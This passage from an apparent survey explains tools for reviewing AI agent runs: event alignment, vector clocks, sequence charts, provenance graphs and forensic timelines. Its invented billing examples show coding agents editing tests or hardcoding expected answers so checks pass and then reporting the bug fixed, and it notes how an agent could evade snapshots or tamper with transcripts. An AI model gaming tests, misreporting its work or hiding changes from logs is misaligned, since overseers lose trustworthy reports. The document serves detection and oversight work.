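4. A summary chart shows how the chosen types of event are distributed before and after time zero.

The University of Maryland's *Lifelines2* page gives an example of alignment with 377 patients who received a contrast agent for a medical scan. Physicians wanted to find the patients who had high creatinine, a sign of kidney trouble, within two weeks of receiving it. They aligned the records on the first dose of contrast agent, ranked them by the number of high readings, examined the summary and zoomed in.

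Wang and colleagues tested alignment on 20 students, faculty and staff because medical professionals were too hard to recruit. The data were artificial records of graduate students' careers. Each participant did four tasks twice, once with alignment and once with only ranking and filtering, using different data of similar complexity each time.

| Task | Time with alignment | Errors with alignment |
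|---|---|---|
| Count students who submitted a paper within a month of their thesis proposal (5 records) | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| The same question (20 records) | 65% faster | Fewer and smaller |
| Count students with at least three papers between proposal and defence | No significant difference | Fewer, on weak evidence |
| Find the most common event within a month of a student's first paper | 62% faster | No significant difference |

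Alignment saved time when participants would otherwise have had to zoom and scroll between records. It made no measurable difference when five records fitted on the screen. The questions named or nearly named the sentinel, the event to align on, and timing began only after participants had planned their approach. In the third task, the most effective choice was to align or filter on the defence alone, but no participant did so. The experiment is therefore better evidence that alignment speeds up comparison than that people know which event to align on.

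A second part of the experiment added thin lines around events to show how long a condition probably lasted. The lines did not save time. There was weak evidence that they reduced errors in the harder of two tasks, but they increased errors in the easier one. One participant said she relied on the lines and felt less need to zoom in and check. In separate interviews, two of four medical professionals mistook the estimated durations for known ones. A display of agent runs should likewise distinguish times recorded in the log from times the software estimated.

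### Runs aligned on the first edit to a test

Suppose a reviewer has the example run and four other invented coding runs and chooses the first edit to a test file as the sentinel. The table leaves out model calls.

| Run | Time of first test edit | Three steps before it | Step after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (the example run) | 477 s | Search documentation, edit program, tests fail | Tests pass |
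| B | 2,140 s | Tests fail, edit program, tests fail | Tests pass |
| C | 65 s | Read specification, read program, read test | Tests fail |
| D | 890 s | Tests fail, read specification, get user's approval | Tests pass |
| E | None | | |

On a common clock, the edits in runs B and C are more than half an hour apart. Aligning the runs on these edits makes their differences easy to see. In runs A and B, the agent tried to repair the program, failed, and then changed the test. In run C, it changed the test before running anything, and the test then failed, as expected if the agent had written a stricter test before starting on the program. In run D, it had read the specification and obtained permission. The reviewer should open A and B first, although the test in run B may simply have been wrong.

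The main danger of aligning runs on an event is that it can hide cheating that doesn't involve that event. In Run E, the agent never touched a test file, but it added a line to the program that returns the expected answer whenever the input matches the test's. LifeLines2 removes records that lack the sentinel event, so it would not show this run. A viewer should at least report how many runs it has removed and let the user list them.

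The missing runs can also lead to wrong conclusions about causes. Even if 80% of edits to tests follow a failed test, failure may not be what drives agents to tamper, because tests may have failed just as often in the runs without such an edit, which are no longer on the screen. To check, the reviewer can align all the runs on the first failed test and count how many agents edited a test afterwards.

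If a run contains several edits to tests, the reviewer must also decide which one to align on. LifeLines2 starts with the first occurrence and lets the user move to the second, third and so on. The first edit is a sensible choice for finding out what prompted an agent to start changing tests. But an agent may write a sound new test early on and weaken it an hour later, and then the last edit before the final test run is more revealing. Aligning on every edit covers both situations but shows the same run several times, so the reviewer must avoid counting the copies as independent cases.

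Duplicate entries make it harder to choose which event to align on. Wang and colleagues describe how a doctor, a cardiologist and a billing clerk can each record the same heart attack on a different day, so that one event looks like three. An agent's log could contain similar duplicates if a tool call failed to return and the program repeated it.

### Clock time or step order

LifeLines and LifeLines2 use clock time, which works badly when a record has long gaps. Suppose the user of the billing agent returns after 14 hours to ask about the fix, and the agent works for another 600 seconds. On a chart 1,000 pixels wide, the wait takes up 977 pixels and each period of work about 12.

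Numbering the steps and giving each one the same width removes the gap. In the original run, each of the twelve steps would be 83 pixels wide, and the edit to the test would be as prominent as the three-minute search. Aligning runs by step number also makes it easier to compare a fast agent with a slow one that took the same steps.

The disadvantage is that the reviewer can no longer see how long anything took or how long the agent waited. An unexplained ten-minute pause, which might mean that part of the log is missing, takes up no space. If two sub-agents work at the same time, their steps have no single natural order, and numbering them by start time can make overlapping steps look sequential.

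One compromise is to keep a time axis but let its scale vary. *V-Model*, a paper that proposes an alternative to LifeLines for patient histories, uses a "dynamic" timeline of this kind. In its comparison of the two, 85% of participants considered the dynamic timeline more appropriate for a patient's history, including 75% of those who had used only LifeLines. V-Model's users answered 95% of questions about a long history correctly, compared with 55% for LifeLines users, and they were faster. These results come from V-Model's designers, and the two displays differed in more than their time scales, so the variable scale may explain only part of the difference.

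The events shown around the sentinel also depend on whether the viewer limits them by clock time or by number of steps. EventFlow, a later tool that handles interval events as well as points, lets users set the limit either way, as Monroe, Wongsuphasawat and colleagues explain in *Exploring Point and Interval Event Patterns*. In the example run, a limit of 30 seconds before the edit to the test would show only the model call at step 9. A limit of three steps would also show the failed test and the attempted repair, which explain why the agent turned to the test file.

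Step order is usually better than clock time for reading what led to an edit, with the duration printed on each step and a visible break at each long pause. The reviewer needs clock time to see what else was happening at that moment, on another machine or in another agent's run.

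## Following messages between several agents

When several agents work at once, a time axis shows what each was doing at a given moment, but not what information it had received. A reviewer has to follow the messages between agents to find out whether one agent's action could have influenced another's. Displays for this purpose give each participant its own column or row, called a swimlane, and draw each message as an arrow from the sender's lane to the recipient's.

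Message displays become useful when agents work in parallel. In the example run, the main agent waited while its sub-agent searched the documentation, so the chart would have only two lanes, with one arrow from the main agent to the sub-agent and one back.

### Order without a shared clock

Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defined what it means for one event to come before another when the participants have no common clock. The relation, "happened before", rests on three rules:

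1. Of two events in the same process (a program, or here an agent, that does one thing after another), the earlier one happened before the later one.
2. The sending of a message happened before its receipt.
3. If *a* happened before *b*, and *b* happened before *c*, then *a* happened before *c*.

Lamport's space-time diagram shows each process as a straight line, each event as a dot and each message as a wavy line between two processes. One event happened before another if a reader can get from the first to the second by moving forward in time along the process and message lines. The first event could then have influenced the second, but it may not have, because an agent can ignore a message it receives. Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other, whatever their clock times.

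In an invented variant of the billing run, the lead agent starts by asking a researcher to check the documentation and a fixer to make the failing test pass. The researcher finds a new rounding rule, which could mean that the test's expected value is out of date. Shortly afterwards, the fixer changes that value. In the drawing, time runs downward but not to scale.

```
Researcher                  Lead agent                    Fixer
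    |                           |                           |
    R1 <-------- task --------- L1                          |
    |                           L2 -------- task ---------> F1
    R2 finds rounding rule      |                           |
    R3 ------- finding -------> L3                          |
    |                           |                           F2 edits test_billing.py
    |                           L4 <------- report -------- F3
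```

| Event | Clock time (s) | Vector clock (researcher, lead, fixer) |
|---|---|---|
| L1: lead sends task to researcher | 0 | (0, 1, 0) |
| L2: lead sends task to fixer | 1 | (0, 2, 0) |
| R1: researcher receives task | 2 | (1, 1, 0) |
| F1: fixer receives task | 3 | (0, 2, 1) |
| R2: researcher finds rounding rule | 40 | (2, 1, 0) |
| R3: researcher sends finding | 41 | (3, 1, 0) |
| L3: lead receives finding | 42 | (3, 3, 0) |
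| F2: fixer edits the test | 44 | (0, 2, 2) |
| F3: fixer reports success | 50 | (0, 2, 3) |
| L4: lead receives report | 51 | (3, 4, 3) |

The last column shows a vector clock, which keeps a separate count for each agent. *Visualizing Distributed System Executions* (Beschastnikh, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives the rules. Each agent starts with zeros and adds one to its own count at every event. Each message carries the sender's counts, and the recipient compares them with its own and keeps the larger number in each position. Just before L3, for example, the lead agent has (0, 2, 0) and the message carries (3, 1, 0). Keeping the larger numbers gives (3, 2, 0), and counting the receipt as an event gives (3, 3, 0).

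One event happened before another if none of its numbers is larger and at least one is smaller, so L1 (0, 1, 0) happened before F2 (0, 2, 2). R2 and F2 are concurrent because R2 has the larger first number and F2 has the larger second and third. Even in this small run, 15 of the 45 pairs are concurrent.

A log sorted by clock time shows that the researcher discovered the new rule at 40 seconds, the lead agent received the finding at 42 and the fixer edited the test at 44. The lead agent never passed the finding on, but a reviewer could easily conclude from this order that the fixer updated the test to follow the rule. The first number in the fixer's vector clock is still 0 when it edits the test, so no message had brought it information from the researcher. The new value may be right, but unless the fixer learned of the rule in some other way, the rule was not its reason for the change.

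Perfectly synchronized clocks would not remove this false impression, since the discovery did come first. Neither would Lamport's logical clocks, which keep a single count per process. If one event happened before another, it always gets the smaller number, but a smaller number doesn't prove that an event happened before another. In this run, the discovery would get the number 3 and the edit the number 4.

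A sorted log can also make an agent appear to have ignored a message it had not yet received. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) describes a group of coding agents in which one runs tests and another, the committer, decides whether to merge a change. The required tests pass, and the committer receives the result. A later check fails, but the committer approves the merge before the message reporting the failure arrives. In a log sorted by sending time, the failure comes before the decision, so the committer seems to have knowingly merged faulty code. The code was still faulty, so the reviewer should look for the problem in the procedure, which let the committer decide before the checks had finished.

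### Standard notations

Telecommunications engineers have a standard notation for drawing message exchanges, the Message Sequence Chart. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, maintains it as Recommendation Z.120. ITU's *Message Sequence Chart (MSC)* (1999) is an earlier edition, and ITU's *Message Sequence Chart (MSC)* (2011), the edition now in force, has the same purpose.

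Each participant has a vertical axis, and time runs from top to bottom without a fixed scale. Events on one axis normally occur in the order shown, and a message must be sent before it is received. The chart implies no other order unless its designer adds one explicitly. In an example from the 1999 edition, one participant sends message m3 and later receives message m4, but either message could arrive first. A reader who compares heights across axes can therefore infer an order that the chart doesn't specify.

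Some less common symbols would be useful for reviewing agents. An arrow ending in a black circle is a lost message, such as a task that never reached a sub-agent. An arrow starting from a white circle is a "found" message of unknown origin, such as an instruction that appeared in an agent's input without a recorded sender. A designer can also mark part of an axis as a "coregion", where events can occur in any order. This suits an agent that starts several tool calls at once.

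Programmers are more likely to know the sequence diagrams of the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a common notation for software design. These diagrams use almost the same layout, with a dashed "lifeline" under each participant, a thin box showing when the participant is active, and frames around loops and alternatives. Engineers often use both notations to plan how a system should behave, so a reviewer may be able to compare a chart of the planned messages with one drawn from the log.

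### ShiViz

Beschastnikh and colleagues built ShiViz, an open-source tool that draws space-time diagrams from real logs. A companion set of libraries, XVector, adds a vector clock to each message and log entry. ShiViz shows the log entries on the left and the diagram on the right, and lines up each entry with its event.

Users can hide a participant, which replaces any connection that ran through it with a dashed line. They can also keep only the participants that communicated with a chosen one. By default, ShiViz merges consecutive events that involve no communication into one large circle labeled with the number of events. This helps when studying how computers coordinate but is risky when reviewing agents, because agents edit files and run commands between messages. If the fixer had made 30 edits between receiving its task and reporting back, the chart would show one circle marked "30",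 and the edit to the test would be hidden inside it.

ShiViz users can search for words, or they can draw a few events and arrows to search for a pattern of communication. The tool highlights the places where the pattern occurs. It has ready-made patterns for a request and its response, for a participant sending a message to most of the others, and for a participant collecting messages from most of the others. Beschastnikh and colleagues describe a developer who searches for requests that got no reply. A reviewer could search in the same way for delegated tasks that were never reported on.

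ShiViz can also show two executions side by side. The user chooses one as the base, and the tool draws a rhombus for every participant or event in the other that has no match in the base. It matches events by their exact text, which works for programs that log fixed phrases. Two runs of a language-model agent rarely contain the same sentences, so ShiViz would draw nearly every message as a rhombus unless someone first replaced the text with event types.

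Two studies tested ShiViz with 109 participants, almost all of them students. In the first, 39 people had an hour to answer fifteen questions about the behaviour of three systems. The study randomly assigned 24 of them to use ShiViz, with a ten-minute introduction, and the other 15 to use the raw logs, including the vector clocks.

| Task | Correct with ShiViz | Correct with raw logs |
|---|---|---|
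| Find requests and responses (two questions) | 96% and 75% | 33% and 20% |
| Examine the exchanges between two computers | 79% | 47% |
| Identify a computer that behaves like another (average of two questions) | 61% | 7% |
| Name the computer that started the exchange | 96% | 100% |
| Find a given event and the computers that logged it | 63% | 87% |
| Explain how two executions differ | 12.5% | 7% |

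The difference was statistically significant on six of the fifteen questions, always in favour of ShiViz. The tool helped most when the answer depended on a pattern across several computers. Ordinary text search was at least as good for finding a known phrase. Almost everyone failed to explain the difference between two executions. This led the designers to add the rhombuses afterwards, so the study did not test them.

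In the second study, 70 students used ShiViz for two assignments in a course on distributed systems. Several groups found bugs with it, including one that let two computers act as coordinator at the same time. The study had no comparison group, and the students described their experience as part of their coursework, which may have encouraged praise. They noted that ShiViz didn't show events that nobody had logged, and that its diagrams became complex when many things happened in parallel.

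### Editing and replaying a conversation

Messages between language-model agents are long, so a reviewer with a chart that shows them as arrows still has to read most of the text. Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, interviewed five Microsoft developers who had built multi-agent systems. The developers reviewed a run by reading a text file of 50 to 100 or more messages. They wanted to pause the agents, go through the messages one at a time and return to an earlier point, but their tools did not allow it. Each time they changed an agent's configuration, they had to restart the whole task, and the error they were trying to fix did not always recur.

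Epperson and colleagues built AGDebugger, which lists the full messages and lets the user deliver waiting messages one at a time. An overview shows each message as a small rectangle in a vertical line, coloured by type, sender or recipient. It can show the order of delivery without lanes or arrows because the underlying software passes all messages through one central queue. But the colour shows only one property at a time, so the user cannot see at a glance both who sent a message and who received it.

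AGDebugger saves each agent's state before every message, so the user can edit an earlier message, reset the agents to that point and let them continue. The overview shows the new attempt as a second column, with a dash at the point of change and the shared earlier messages faded. In the billing variant, a reviewer could add "do not change the tests" to the fixer's task and see whether it still made the edit. A model can respond differently to the same text, so the reviewer would have to run both versions several times to tell whether the added instruction made the difference. When it resets the agents, AGDebugger can also return a web browser to the right page, but it can't undo outside actions such as sending an email.

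A two-part study used two failed runs, of 71 and 90 messages, in which a team of five agents attempted web-research tasks. In the first part, six participants looked for errors in one run with AGDebugger and in the other with a version that lacked the overview and resetting. They described the errors equally well with both versions, although five of the six preferred the full one. They spent about 10 of their 15 minutes reading before trying an edit.

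In the second part of the study, eight other participants received a list of the known errors and had 30 minutes to steer one failed run to the right answer. Two succeeded, both by editing a message near the beginning. The group made 24 edits, of which 14 added more specific instructions. On average, they rated resetting 4.9 out of 5 and the overview 4.1. The study shows that developers liked the tool, but not that it helped them find more errors. Six people took part in the comparison, so only a very large difference would have been visible. Later work has tried to reduce the amount of reading. *DiLLS* (Sheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), for example, proposes layered summaries of agent behaviour.

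### A display for simulated societies

An early display for larger groups came from research on simulated societies, in which language-model agents live in a virtual town. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *AgentLens*, watched four developers and four lay users explore a simulation with 25 agents. The existing replay showed everything at a fixed level of detail, and users had to wind it back and forth to find out why an agent had done something. (A Salesforce product for inspecting agents is also called AgentLens but is unrelated.)

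AgentLens draws each agent as a coloured curve, with time on the horizontal axis and the agent's location on the vertical axis. When agents interact, their curves move closer together and the area between them fills with colour. Clicking on a curve opens a timeline of that agent's perceptions, decisions and actions, and the replay jumps to the same moment. Lu and colleagues report that the system helped the fourteen people who tried it follow the agents. Coding agents have no location in this sense, but a designer could use each one's working directory instead.

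AgentLens also suggests causes for an action. Some come directly from the log, when the software has recorded which memory an agent used. For the rest, AgentLens looks for earlier events with similar text. Text matching could mislead a reviewer in the same way as the sorted log. In the billing variant, the researcher's finding came before the fixer's edit and concerns the same value, so AgentLens might link the two even though no message connected them.

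### Crowded charts and missing arrows

Each sub-agent adds a lane. On a chart 1,200 pixels wide, 40 agents would get 30 pixels each, too little for a readable name. Messages to everyone crowd the chart even more. If each of 20 agents sends one message to all the others, the chart needs 380 arrows. Placing the lead agent in the middle, as in the drawing above, avoids crossings when all messages go through it. For other patterns, no fast general method is known for finding the lane order with the fewest crossings, and ShiViz sorts lanes by number of events or by order of appearance in the log.

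In Bollig's tests, the tracking data attached to each message also grew, from 1.1 to 17 kilobytes as the number of participants rose from 2 to 32. ShiViz took about 22 seconds to draw 12,000 events, and one researcher with a log of 70 million events could display only about 4,000 at a time. Reviewers therefore need to filter large runs before drawing them, which may remove an important message.

If a message never arrives, ShiViz draws no arrow and cannot identify the sender's event as a send, so a lost task looks like any other step. Lamport described a harder case, in which a person enters a request on one computer and then telephones a friend, who enters another request on a different computer. The first request led to the second, but the computers have no record of the call and may put the requests in the wrong order.

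Agents that share a folder can also pass information without sending messages. If the researcher had saved the rounding rule in a notes file and the fixer had read it, the rule could have been the reason for the edit. The chart would look the same, and the vector clocks would still make the two events concurrent. Accurate clock times could rule out the notes file if the edit had come first, because an event cannot influence anything earlier, but they cannot show that the fixer read the file. For that, the log must record which agent wrote and read each file, so that software can treat a write as sending a message and a later read as receiving it.

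## Tracing what a run changed and what each result depended on

If a log records which steps read and wrote each file, software can draw those connections as a provenance graph. A reviewer can follow the graph back from a suspicious result to everything that could have influenced it, or forward from a suspicious change to everything it could have affected.

### The PROV model

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published a general model for such graphs. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines three kinds of node:

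- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a test result.
- An activity happens over a period of time and acts on entities, as editing a file does.
- An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. It can be a person, a company or a program.

Two relations connect most of the graph. An activity "used" the entities it drew on, and an entity "was generated by" the activity that produced it. PROV can also record that one agent acted on behalf of another, in which case the delegating agent keeps some responsibility for the outcome. In the example run, the sub-agent that searched the documentation acted on behalf of the main agent.

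An entity has fixed aspects, so a thing that changes is represented as several entities. In W3C's example, driving a car from Boston to Cambridge is an activity that uses "car in Boston" and generates "car in Cambridge". Similarly, editing a file uses one version of it and generates the next.

### The example run as a graph

| Step | Used | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Run tests | billing.py v1, test_billing.py v1 | Result: fail |
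| 7. Edit billing.py | billing.py v1 | billing.py v2 |
| 8. Run tests | billing.py v2, test_billing.py v1 | Result: fail |
| 10. Edit test_billing.py | test_billing.py v1 | test_billing.py v2 |
| 11. Run tests | billing.py v2, test_billing.py v2 | Result: pass |
| 12. Model call | Result: pass, and the rest of the prompt | Final report |

The drawing shows the part of the graph that leads to the report, with step numbers in brackets. The arrows follow the flow of data.

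```
billing.py v1 --------> [7] --> billing.py v2 -------+

|

+--> [11] --> pass --> [12] --> report

|
test_billing.py v1 --> [10] --> test_billing.py v2 --+
```

Tracing back from "pass" leads to step 11, which used version 2 of both billing.py and the test file. The failed test at step 8 used the same version of billing.py but version 1 of the test file. Unless the result depends on chance or on something outside these two files, the edit to the test file at step 10 turned the failure into a pass.

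Tracing forwards from that edit leads to the new test file, then the passing test, then the final report, so the agent's statement that the bug is fixed depends on the edit. If another agent had then released the program because the tests passed, the release would also depend on the edit.

A path shows only that one thing could have affected another. W3C illustrates this with an artist who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The activity of painting used that paint, but the picture does not derive from it.

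### Working back from a break-in

Security investigators have long traced damage on computers in this way. BackTracker, which Samuel King and Peter Chen of the University of Michigan presented in 2003, starts from a sign of a break-in, such as an altered system file. It logs the requests that programs make to the operating system, for example to start another program or write a file. It then reads the log from the end to the beginning:

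1. The graph starts with the suspicious object and the time by which the investigator knows that something was wrong with it.
2. For each event, the software checks whether it affected an object already in the graph before that object's time limit.
3. If it did, the source of the event joins the graph, and the time of the event becomes the source's own limit.

The time limits rule out impossible links. A program that read a file at 10:00 cannot depend on what someone wrote to the file at 10:05.

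King and Chen tested BackTracker on a vulnerable computer they had set up to attract real attackers. One 24-hour log contained 155,344 objects and about 1.2 million events. Tracing back from an altered login program reduced these to 5,281 objects and 9,825 events, and pruning left 24 objects and 28 events. The remaining graph showed that an attacker had entered through the web server and downloaded a program. One of the researchers later ran the program out of curiosity.

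The pruning hid files that programs had read but not changed, helper programs that only returned an answer to the program that started them, and a few files that almost every session reads and writes, such as the record of logins. Hiding these shared files can remove a real link. Hiding unchanged files is safer in a study of break-ins, because the attacker did not alter them during the period studied. Hiding them would be a mistake in agent review, because a language model can follow an instruction in a file it only reads.

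### When everything seems connected

Backward tracing breaks down when one program runs for a long time and handles many unrelated inputs. *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (Lee, Zhang and Xu) describes a user who keeps an email program and a web browser open. In 29 minutes the user reads 14 emails and visits 11 websites, and a link in one email leads to a malicious program. The investigator traces the program back to the browser, but the graph connects the browser to 225 network connections, any of which could be the source. In this problem, called dependency explosion, every output of a long-lived process appears to depend on every earlier input.

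Choosing the connection closest in time does not work. Here, that was a harmless connection to Google, because the browser delayed writing the file while it dealt with other pages. Lee and colleagues' tool, BEEP, instead splits each process into units. Most long-running programs repeat a loop that waits for an event, such as a click or an incoming message, and then handles it. BEEP treats each pass through the loop as a unit and records when one unit hands work to another. The graph for the malicious program shrank from 354 edges to 23 and still contained the email that started the attack. Across three staged attacks, BEEP's graphs were about 41 times smaller than ordinary ones.

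Other methods keep the coarse log and prune the graph by rules of thumb. *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (2020) argues that these methods only reduce the problem, and that solving it requires recording finer detail. Some of the methods assume that an attack always involves unusual connections, but one known attack used only the ordinary workflow of git, a tool for tracking versions of code. The example agent also tampered through ordinary actions, by editing a file and running the tests.

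In an agent run, the model corresponds to the long-lived browser. Each prompt usually contains the conversation so far, so even when the run is split into separate model calls, each call could depend on every earlier result. If software assumes that each step depended on all earlier ones, the example run has 66 links and a run of 1,000 steps has 499,500. *GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) found that a graph built on this assumption reflects only the size of the run.

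### Making a large graph readable

Even a correct graph can be too large to read. In *Evaluation of Filesystem Provenance Visualization Tools*, Borkin, Yeh and colleagues (2013) report that a recording of one five-minute software build contained 46,100 nodes and 157,455 edges. They compared two displays for such data. Orbiter draws the usual diagram of boxes and connecting lines, which the user explores by zooming and dragging. InProv, their own design, arranges files and processes as segments of a ring and draws the links across the middle. A thicker segment stands for a group and opens into a new ring.

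The study also compared two ways of forming the groups. The conventional method groups each process with the files directly connected to it and arranges the groups by which process started which. The new method sorts all events by time and starts a new group wherever the gap between two events is more than twice the average.

Twenty-seven IT staff, scientists and provenance experts each answered eight questions, such as which process had aligned a set of medical images. Overall accuracy was similar, at 73% with InProv and 67% with Orbiter. On large graphs, with 1,192 to 5,480 nodes, InProv's users were more accurate (65% against 50%) and faster (167 seconds against 206). The grouping mattered more than the layout:

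| Correct answers on large graphs | Grouped by process | Grouped by time |
|---|---|---|
| InProv (ring) | 38% | 89% |
| Orbiter (boxes and lines) | 38% | 61% |

Participants most often answered wrongly because they ran out of time after five minutes. The other common reason was that they got lost in the levels of groups. Both problems happened more often with the process groups, which formed a deeper hierarchy. Participants had to work out what had happened on a computer, not whether anything was wrong, so the result is better evidence that time grouping helps people get oriented than that it helps them find misconduct.

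Gaps in time also mean something different in an agent run. In the example run, the only gap long enough for the rule to make a break comes after the start of the three-minute documentation search, when the agent was waiting for a slow tool, not turning to a new task. The method also merges the versions of a file, which would erase the difference between the tests at steps 8 and 11.

### Saving every version of the files

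Telling versions apart requires saving them during the run. AgentStepper, the display that Hutter and Pradel compared with raw logs, saves a snapshot of the agent's working folder after each tool call. The snapshots appear as a history beside the conversation, and clicking one shows which lines changed. For step 10, a reviewer would see the old and new expected values together.

A snapshot after each call misses anything the agent changes and restores within the call. RepairAgent, one of the three agents in the evaluation, can undo a repair that fails its tests, so Hutter and Pradel had to add a snapshot before the reversal. An agent could also alter a test, run it and restore the original in a single command, and the history would show no change. Snapshots also show only what a step wrote, so the graph's "used" links need a separate record of what each step read.

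AgentStepper can also pause a run in progress at breakpoints before and after each model call or tool call. The user can then change the prompt, the response, the tool's arguments or its output. In the billing run, the user could pause at step 10, before the edit took effect. Connecting AgentStepper to an agent required changing 39 to 42 lines of code.

The user study did not test these controls, because participants examined finished runs. Hutter and Pradel call AgentStepper's advantage in finding bugs statistically significant, but if the display made no difference, a gap at least as large as theirs would occur about one time in five for each bug. The clearer benefit was lower frustration, which AgentStepper users rated at 2.4 out of 7, against 5.4 for the other participants.

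### Recovering links from an ordinary log

Many runs leave neither snapshots nor a record of file access. AgentTrails, a prototype that Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTTRAILS*, describe, reconstructs a provenance graph from the chronological log alone. Tool calls become activities, and their inputs and outputs become entities. The software then looks for links in three stages:

1. It collects identifying text from each tool's response, such as file names, web addresses and storage identifiers. If a later call's arguments contain the same text, it adds an exact link.
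2. It looks for weaker signs, such as a number, search term or column name that appears in an earlier response and a later argument. It stores these matches as candidates.
3. A language model reviews the draft graph and the candidates and proposes changes. The software accepts a change only if the nodes exist, the cause comes before the effect, and the link connects an activity with an entity.

The three kinds of link remain distinguishable, so a reviewer can check where each came from. AgentTrails avoids one form of dependency explosion by linking specific pieces of text rather than whole prompts, but this means it can miss links that leave no matching text. If the command at step 11 in the example run is just "run tests", with no file names, there would be no exact link from the edited test to the passing result, which is the link the reviewer most needs.

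Wu and colleagues demonstrate AgentTrails on a physics calculation and a gene analysis. They have also marked 234 correct links by hand in ten logs, but have not yet published how many of those links AgentTrails recovers. They have not tested the system with users.

### Merging several runs into one graph

AgentTrails can also combine graphs from several runs into a "joined quotient graph", in which each node is a cluster of similar tool calls. The software compares calls on five features: the tool's name, the structure of its inputs and outputs, its neighbours in the graph, the sources it ultimately depends on, and keywords. It scores the similarity of two calls on each feature from 0 to 1, takes a weighted average of the scores, and clusters calls with high similarity. If several runs link the same two clusters, the links merge into one, and a thicker line shows greater support.

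This tolerates differences in order and repetition that would defeat a step-by-step comparison, but it can also merge steps that a reviewer needs to keep apart. Suppose an honest run edits billing.py a second time where the example run edits the test. If the two edits match on every feature except keywords and all the weights are equal, their similarity is 0.8. A system that merges calls above 0.7 would show one well-supported "edit file" node, with the tampering inside it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the weights still need principled tuning. A reviewer can expand a merged node to see its members, but has to suspect it first. (Other ways of comparing runs avoid merging the graphs.)

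### Observed and inferred links

Zhao proposes marking each link with the kind of evidence behind it. A link is observed if the log shows the access, declared if someone added logging to record it, and inferred if it rests on an assumption. The example run could contain all three:

| Link | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Step 10 changed test_billing.py | The edit command names the file | Observed |
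| Step 11 read the changed test | Extra logging lists the files that the test program opened | Declared |
| The documentation suggested the new expected value | The same number appears in both | Inferred |

An inferred link can make tampering look justified. Suppose the failed test at step 8 reported that it expected 10.50 and got 10.45, and the agent then changed the expected value to 10.45. Matching the numbers would correctly suggest that the agent had copied the program's wrong answer into the test. But if 10.45 also appeared in an unrelated example in the documentation, the same method would link the documentation to the edit, and the reviewer might conclude that the agent had corrected an outdated test. In another run, a chance match could make an honest edit look like copying.

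Errors also accumulate along a path. If each inferred link has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, a chain of five has only a 59% chance of being entirely right. A viewer should therefore draw inferred links differently, for example as dashed lines, and show the matching text when the reviewer clicks on one. For a stronger check on an important link, the reviewer can replay the run without the suspected source and see whether the agent still takes the same action. *Agent libOS* (2026) cites AttriGuard, which uses such replays to infer whether a tool call came from the user's intent or from untrusted material.

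The shape of a graph is not necessarily meaningful, even when its links are marked as observed, so a tangled graph is not in itself a sign of trouble. Zhao built graphs of observed links from six collections of agent runs and used four summary measures, such as links per step, to predict which runs had failed. Rewired graphs, in which each step depended on the same number of earlier steps but on different ones, predicted failure about as well. Rewiring could not change two of the measures, so the test could have missed a real difference. Zhao also did not examine what a person learns by following a particular link.

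A link can correctly show what a step depended on without showing that the step was justified. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evidence that supports a conclusion from events that only influenced it. The passing test at step 11 influenced the agent's report, but it does not support the claim that the bug is fixed, because the agent had changed what the test checks.

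## Checking a run against independent system logs

Waterfalls, message diagrams and provenance graphs can all contain the same mistake, because they usually come from the log that the agent's own software writes. Other records of the run often exist. The operating system can log which files changed, and a proxy (a server that passes requests on to the internet) can log which sites the agent's computer contacted. A reviewer can merge these records with the trace to find actions that are in one record but not in another.

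### What the agent's own records miss

According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), each existing approach to investigating AI systems covers only one type of system, one phase of an investigation or one level of access. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined what OpenClaw leaves on a computer's disk. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that can run commands and send emails. Gruber and Hilgert copied the disk after each action in a series and compared the copies to see which files had changed.

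The richest record was the session transcript, which pairs every tool call with its result. OpenClaw also keeps a running log of when each tool call started and ended, using the same identifiers as the transcript. A call that is in the log but not in the transcript suggests that someone tampered with the transcript.

A reviewer has to make this comparison quickly, because OpenClaw deletes running logs more than 24 hours old when it starts up. Restarting it could therefore destroy the evidence. The log also isn't fully independent, because the same program writes both records on the same computer, and an agent that can run commands there may be able to change both.

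Both records also stop at the tool call, so if the agent runs the tests, the records don't show which other files the test program changed or which servers it contacted. Gruber and Hilgert add that an investigator can rebuild earlier versions of a file from the edits in the transcript, but will miss any change made outside the agent's tools.

### Building a super-timeline

Investigators of computer crime face a similar problem and solve it with a super-timeline, a chronological list merged from many independent logs and file timestamps. An early tool for this was Zeitline, a graphical editor in which Buchholz and Falk combined file times with system and firewall logs. *Mastering the Super Timeline With log2timeline* (Guðjónsson, 2010) describes a program that automates most of the work. Its successor, Plaso, is a rewrite in Python.

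Before such tools, investigators relied mainly on the times that a computer stores for each file. There are up to four, abbreviated MACB: when the content was last modified, when the file was last accessed, when the information about the file (such as its location on the disk) last changed, and when the file was created, or "born". The meanings vary between file systems. FAT, an older disk format, stores the creation time in the third field. EXT3, a Linux format, used the fourth for the deletion time. Its successor, ext4, stores the creation time there, but not all tools can read it, according to the security blog Count Upon Security.

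File times can mislead even when they are correct. A virus scan can update the access time of every file on a disk, and some systems don't update access times at all. The computer also keeps only the latest time of each kind. If the billing agent had edited test_billing.py twice, the second edit would have replaced the first edit's time. A file's contents are often more useful than its timestamps, since a log file may contain thousands of dated entries.

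A super-timeline includes those entries. An investigator builds one in seven steps:

1. Collect the sources. These include a copy of the disk and, ideally, logs from other devices, such as a firewall. Log2timeline can search a whole folder and test each file against the formats it recognizes, of which there were 26 in version 0.50.
2. Parse the timestamps. A separate module for each format extracts every time, together with a description of the event, its source and, where available, the user and computer.
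3. Normalize the time zones. Log2timeline converts each time to the number of seconds since January 1, 1970, in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). The investigator has to supply the computer's own time zone, because many logs don't state it.
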